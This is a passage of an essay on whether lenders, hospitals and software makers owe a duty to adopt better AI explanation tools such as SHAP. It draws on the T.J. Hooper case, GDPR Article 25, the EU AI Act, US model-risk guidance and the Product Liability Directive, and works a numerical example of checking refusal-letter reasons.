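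The second premise is too simple, because research can also show that an existing account is worse than people thought. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem showed that the feature-importance scores lenders already had could not support some of the conclusions people drew from them, but it gave lenders no new tool. A more accurate premise is that knowledge about which accounts are good improves. As it does, decision makers sometimes owe more and sometimes have to stop doing something.

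Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, defend a version of the first premise. They describe "a binding obligation to develop and implement XAI technologies" and derive it from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea that moral duties are reciprocal. A business owner who wants a bank to judge her loan application on merit must accept that she would owe the same to the bank's employee if they swapped places. Both must be able to give and weigh reasons. An employee who approves a model's output without knowing the reasons for it can justify the decision only by pointing to the output, and Brand and Nannini think this makes the employee the model's instrument. An explanation lets the employee decide whether the reasons are good.

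This works best when the employee has only the model's output. If she reads the file and reaches her own view, she can give her own reasons even if nobody can explain the model.

### Review, adopt or wait

The weakest version of the duty is to regularly review the available explanation tools. The stronger versions depend on it, because a lender that had to adopt only the tools it knew about could avoid the duty by not looking for new ones.

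A stronger version of the duty requires a decision maker to adopt a tool once somebody has validated it and its cost is proportionate. Brand and Nannini imply something like this when they call for independent testing of explanation systems, against criteria that change as the technology advances. Their proposal concerns testing and policy, so applying it to individual banks or hospitals goes further than they do. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) are more direct in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* They discuss company directors, who under German law must check an expert's advice for plausibility before relying on it. If a model's decisions can technically be explained better than human ones, they see no reason why the law should not require the better explanation.

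The strongest version of this duty is to deploy no system until the tools are good enough. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, came close to this position in 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which describes a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. He expected that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". But he bet that tools able to reliably diagnose even very advanced models would take another five to ten years. If both estimates are right, the systems would arrive first, and a strict duty to wait would keep them out of use for years.

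Amodei thought it was too early to legally require companies even to examine their models with interpretability tools, because nobody could say what such a law should specify. He wanted companies to disclose how they use the tools and more researchers to work on them. He also wanted export controls on chips, to allow more time for that work. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, but in December 2026 its interpretability team still did not consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

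Brand and Nannini's reasoning, taken strictly, also implies the strongest version, although they do not say so. If no existing tool gives the employee correct reasons, she cannot rely on the model without becoming its instrument.

The harm from waiting depends on the alternatives. A lender that cannot explain its black box can often use a readable model in the meantime and lose little accuracy, so it is reasonable to give the lender a duty to wait. A hospital with no readable model for its scans would have to give up correct diagnoses if it waited. A duty to adopt validated tools seems about right for the hospital, provided trials have shown its model to be reliable.

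### Tugboats without radios

Lawyers have a well-known precedent for a duty that changes with technology. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight, in fair weather. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and each tug lost a barge.

The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts by radio, but the sets on the two tugs belonged to crew members and did not work. Whitney's case brief, *The T.J. Hooper*, includes the court's finding that only one company on the coast equipped its tugs with radios. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* describes four other tows that had taken shelter after the morning forecast. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have turned in for shelter if he had received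 a similar report.

Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable even though it had done what nearly everyone else did, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He noted that a suitable radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and protected the barges well. A working radio would also have prevented this loss.

SHAP costs even less than a radio did, since the software is free, but it is less reliable. A radio that sometimes received the forecast for a different coast would not have helped the tugs, and Hand would have had no reason to require it. The case therefore supports a duty to adopt new tools only if they work reliably.

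The duty can also rest on reasonable care. The tugs' owner owed reasonable care to the owners of the barges and the coal, which included equipping the tugs with radios, even though it owed nobody an explanation of the weather. So someone who denies that people have a right to an explanation can still accept that a hospital must use the best available tools to look for faults like the asthma rule.

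Later courts have differed in how readily they apply the idea. One decision quoted by Go Syfert cites a 1974 Washington State case that found eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people that young. In a 1996 case about boat building, a federal appeals court wanted good reason before concluding that a whole industry had lagged.

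### "State of the art" in European law

American courts usually apply the *Hooper* principle after something has gone wrong. Article 25 of the EU's GDPR imposes a similar duty in advance by requiring organisations to build data protection into their systems, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, the purpose of the processing and the risk to people.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, treats this as a continuing duty. Under its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), organisations must keep up with technological progress and regularly review whether their measures still work throughout the life of a system. This also applies to systems older than the GDPR.

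Article 25 does not mention explanations, but Loredan argues in her law dissertation, *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, that they are among the measures it covers, because people need them to exercise their other rights. If she is right, an organisation choosing an explanation method would have to start from what is currently on the market. When Loredan surveyed the options in August 2025, most were feature-importance methods such as SHAP and LIME. She thinks contrastive explanations, which compare the decision with a more favourable one, may suit data protection law better.

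Her survey exposes a weakness in the standard. If "state of the art" means what experts commonly use, a lender that uses SHAP complies, regardless of what researchers have proved about it. Hand avoided this problem by letting courts decide whether common practice is good enough. Regulators could read Article 25 the same way, since it also requires measures to be effective.

The EU's AI Act has a similar clause. High-risk systems must meet its requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and one requirement is that the organisations using these systems can interpret their output. The words "generally acknowledged" probably delay any duty to use a new tool, because the tool counts only after experts broadly accept it. Developers therefore don't have to follow every new paper, but they may also be able to keep using an old method for years after researchers have found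 its faults.

### Banks and software makers

American bank regulators have moved towards letting banks decide whether to adopt better interpretability tools. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, meaning the harm a bank can suffer by relying on a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists "interpretability measures" among the ways to check that a model's design is sound. It also makes the frequency and scope of monitoring depend partly on whether new data or modelling approaches have become available, which amounts to a mild duty to review.

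The guidance is not enforceable, however. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The regulators plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI but had not yet done so in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). For now, a US lender's firmest obligation is to give specific and accurate reasons in its refusal letters.

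The EU's new Product Liability Directive is stricter, but it protects different people. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software. Fresz and colleagues explain that it covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data. A wrongly refused loan is none of these, so the directive does little for credit applicants and matters more for medical software.

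A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, either when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it. Fresz and colleagues add that a manufacturer cannot use this defence just because it could not foresee how its AI would behave. Manufacturers must also supply the updates needed to keep software safe.

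Better interpretability tools could therefore narrow the defence. Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that sends asthmatics with pneumonia home, and one of these patients dies. The company could hardly argue that nobody could have found the fault, because Caruana and colleagues published a way of finding it in 2015. No court has yet decided such a case under the directive, but the reasoning depends on whether the method could have revealed the defect, not on how many companies use it.

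### Objections

A new tool can give plausible explanations that don't faithfully describe how the model works. Fresz and colleagues warn that incorrect explanations may make people rely on a model more and examine it less, so a lender that adopts such a tool can leave its applicants worse off. This is a decisive objection to a duty to adopt tools just because they are new, but not to the middle version of the duty, which requires validating them first. Frequent changes of tool also give a lender more chances to pick convenient reasons, so it should announce in advance what evidence would make it switch.

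Cost is harder to deal with because it weighs more heavily on small lenders. If a better tool costs €60,000 a year to test and run, a bank that refuses 60,000 applicants a year pays €1 for each, while a lender that refuses 300 pays €200. According to Penningtons' *Data protection by design and by default*, the EDPB holds that being unable to afford effective data protection is no excuse for failing to provide it. American guidance mostly leaves smaller banks alone. Neither approach is quite right. An applicant needs a correct reason just as much from a small lender as from a large one, but the small lender can give it without an expensive tool. It can use a points table that its staff can read, or share a tool with other lenders.

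The decision maker often lacks the access it needs. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that a single decision may involve a software supplier, a cloud company and the developer of the underlying model, each holding part of the evidence. The organisation that owes the explanation may hold very little of it. Nobody can have a duty to run a tool on values they cannot see, but a lender can demand in its contracts the right to run changed applications through the model, a record of which version made each decision, and notice of updates. The right to run changed applications is enough for SHAP and for counterfactuals, and it does not require the supplier to hand over its code.

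Suppliers have responsibilities too. Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines on data protection by design and by default* reports that regulators want technology providers to tell their customers when the state of the art changes. Often only a language model's developer can use tools that read its activations, so a duty that fell on lenders alone would not reach the party able to fulfil it.

Finally, organisations may use explanations to deflect complaints. Brand and Nannini call a related danger "ethics-washing", where vague rules let companies satisfy a requirement with generic information. The Irish study of court decisions gives some reason to worry, because even a general description of the AI made people less inclined to appeal. If courts chose tools by how satisfied people were, they could end up with the one that best discouraged justified appeals. A good test would instead count the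 errors that people find with the tool.

### A lender that adopted SHAP in 2019

A hypothetical US lender has used SHAP since 2019 to choose "reason codes", the short reasons in its refusal letters. Each letter names the feature with the worst SHAP value, or several if they tie. This was defensible in 2019 because the method had a mathematical basis and the official commentary on the lending rules accepted comparisons with the average applicant. Even then, the lender could have tested its letters by changing the named feature and rerunning the model.

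Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which circulated from 2022 and appeared in a journal in 2024, shows that one cannot generally tell from SHAP values whether raising a feature would raise the score. The lender should have immediately removed from its letters any hint that improving the named feature would bring approval. It also had reason to check the letters, but not yet to abandon SHAP, because a theorem about models in general does not establish that this lender's letters are wrong.

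The invented bank shows what such a check can find. Its formula is 0.2 + 0.4·I·D + 0.2·P, it approves from 0.55, and it refuses six equally common kinds of applicant:

| Income, record, district | Score | Reason in the letter (SHAP value) | Score if that reason changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | District (−0.10) | 0.4, refused |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.4 | Income and record (−0.05 each) | 0.8, approved |
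| 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | Record (−0.15) | 0.6, approved |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.2 | Income (−0.15) | 0.6, approved |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.4 | Record (−0.15) | 0.8, approved |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | Income (−0.15) | 0.8, approved |

Five of the six letters give a reason that, if changed, would have reversed the refusal. The letter to applicants with nothing in their favour gives the district as the reason, but changing the district would not have reversed the refusal.

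A real lender cannot list every kind of applicant, but it can check a random sample. If a share r of its letters fail this test, the probability that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.01, a sample of 299 letters gives a probability of 95%. A lender could do this in an afternoon once it had decided what "changing" a feature means, for example setting it to the typical value among applicants who barely passed.

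If letters fail, the lender should look for the smallest change that reverses each refusal. With 50 features and one alternative value for each, there are 50 single changes and 1,225 pairs. Testing them all takes 1,275 runs of the model, which is little computing for a model made of decision trees. Some refusals will take three or more changes to reverse, and the lender would have to search further for those. It would also have to confirm that the new reasons satisfy the lending rules.

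The Bank of England analysts' simulation of June 2026 tested importance rankings against the process that generated the data. It is therefore a reason to stop using SHAP to tell managers or customers what makes people default. It is a weaker reason to change the letters, because they are about the model.

Scoring related features as a group, as the analysts suggest, would also cause problems in a refusal letter. "Your credit history" may be a more stable reason than "age of your oldest account", but the law requires specific reasons, and an applicant can do less with the vaguer one.

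A lender that checked its letters in 2024 and found them accurate could reasonably have kept using SHAP for this purpose. A lender that never checked failed in its duty, even if its letters happened to be accurate.

### Dropping a tool and correcting old letters

If the lender finds that one letter in six gives the wrong reason, it cannot keep sending such letters until it can afford a better tool. Cost can excuse a lender from buying a tool, but it is a poor excuse for telling people things the lender has reason to believe are false. The lender also cannot leave the reason out, because the law requires one, so it would need to have staff check the letters or switch to a model it can explain. Its developers could still use SHAP to look for suspicious features.

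Whether the lender must also reopen past decisions depends on how it used the tool. Here, it used SHAP only to explain its refusals. The applicant with 0 on all three features scored 0.2 and was rightly refused by the bank's own standard, so reconsidering that application with the same data would lead to the same refusal.

The wrong letter may still have done harm, because someone told that the district was to blame had no reason to check whether the default and the salary on file were correct. The lender therefore owes these applicants a corrected letter, and a new decision if they then find an error. It does not owe this to the other five groups, whose letters passed the test.

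The case is different if the lender relied on SHAP to conclude that the model did not discriminate, because it has then lost part of its evidence that the decisions themselves were fair. The lender should test the model directly, for example by comparing outcomes between groups, and reopen refusals if it finds discrimination.

It also matters whether a decision still affects the person. A small loan refused in 2019 may no longer matter to anybody, but a prison sentence or a teacher's dismissal can affect someone for decades, so a court or school district has less excuse for leaving an old error uncorrected.

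One worry is that a duty to correct old explanations would penalize lenders for openness, since a lender that gave detailed reasons has more to correct than one that gave vague ones. Separating correction from blame avoids this, and German product law already does so to some extent. Fresz and colleagues list monitoring, warning and recall among a manufacturer's duties, and these continue after a sale. A lender that followed good practice in 2019 need not pay a penalty for its old letters, but it should correct them once it knows they mislead.

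All of this requires records. Piernot notes that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. A lender that has since updated its model may be unable to find out which of its letters were wrong. It should therefore have kept the model version, inputs and SHAP baseline with each decision from the start, for as long as data protection law allowed.

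### What evidence should trigger adoption?

Fresz and colleagues list the properties an explanation needs for particular legal purposes. For someone contesting a decision, these include correctness, consistency between runs and an estimate of the model's confidence. They admit that there is no standard way to measure these properties, and suggest using agreement between several methods as a proxy for correctness. This gives agreement too much weight, because methods can share a fault, as all five did in the experiment with watermarked photographs.

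A better trigger would be a set of tests that a tool has to pass for a stated purpose:

1. It gives the right answer for models whose workings the testers know, built to resemble the decision maker's own model and with similarly correlated features.
2. It raises few false alarms on models without the fault it is supposed to detect.
3. When people use it, they find more of the wrong decisions without disputing many more of the right ones.
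4. Someone other than its developer has repeated these results.
5. It answers the question better, or more cheaply, than running the model on changed cases.

Not every use needs all five. A developer who will confirm each suspicion by other means can start using a tool once it passes the first two, and can tolerate some false alarms. A tool used to write letters to applicants should pass all five, because the applicants cannot check its output.

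Small lenders can't run such trials themselves, which is a good argument for the independent testing that Brand and Nannini propose. A public body could publish the results for each type of model and purpose. A lender would then have until its next scheduled model review to adopt a tool that passed or explain why the cost was disproportionate. The fifth test would spare many lenders this expense, because a lender that can already tell an applicant exactly what would have reversed the refusal has no duty to buy a tool that estimates the answer.
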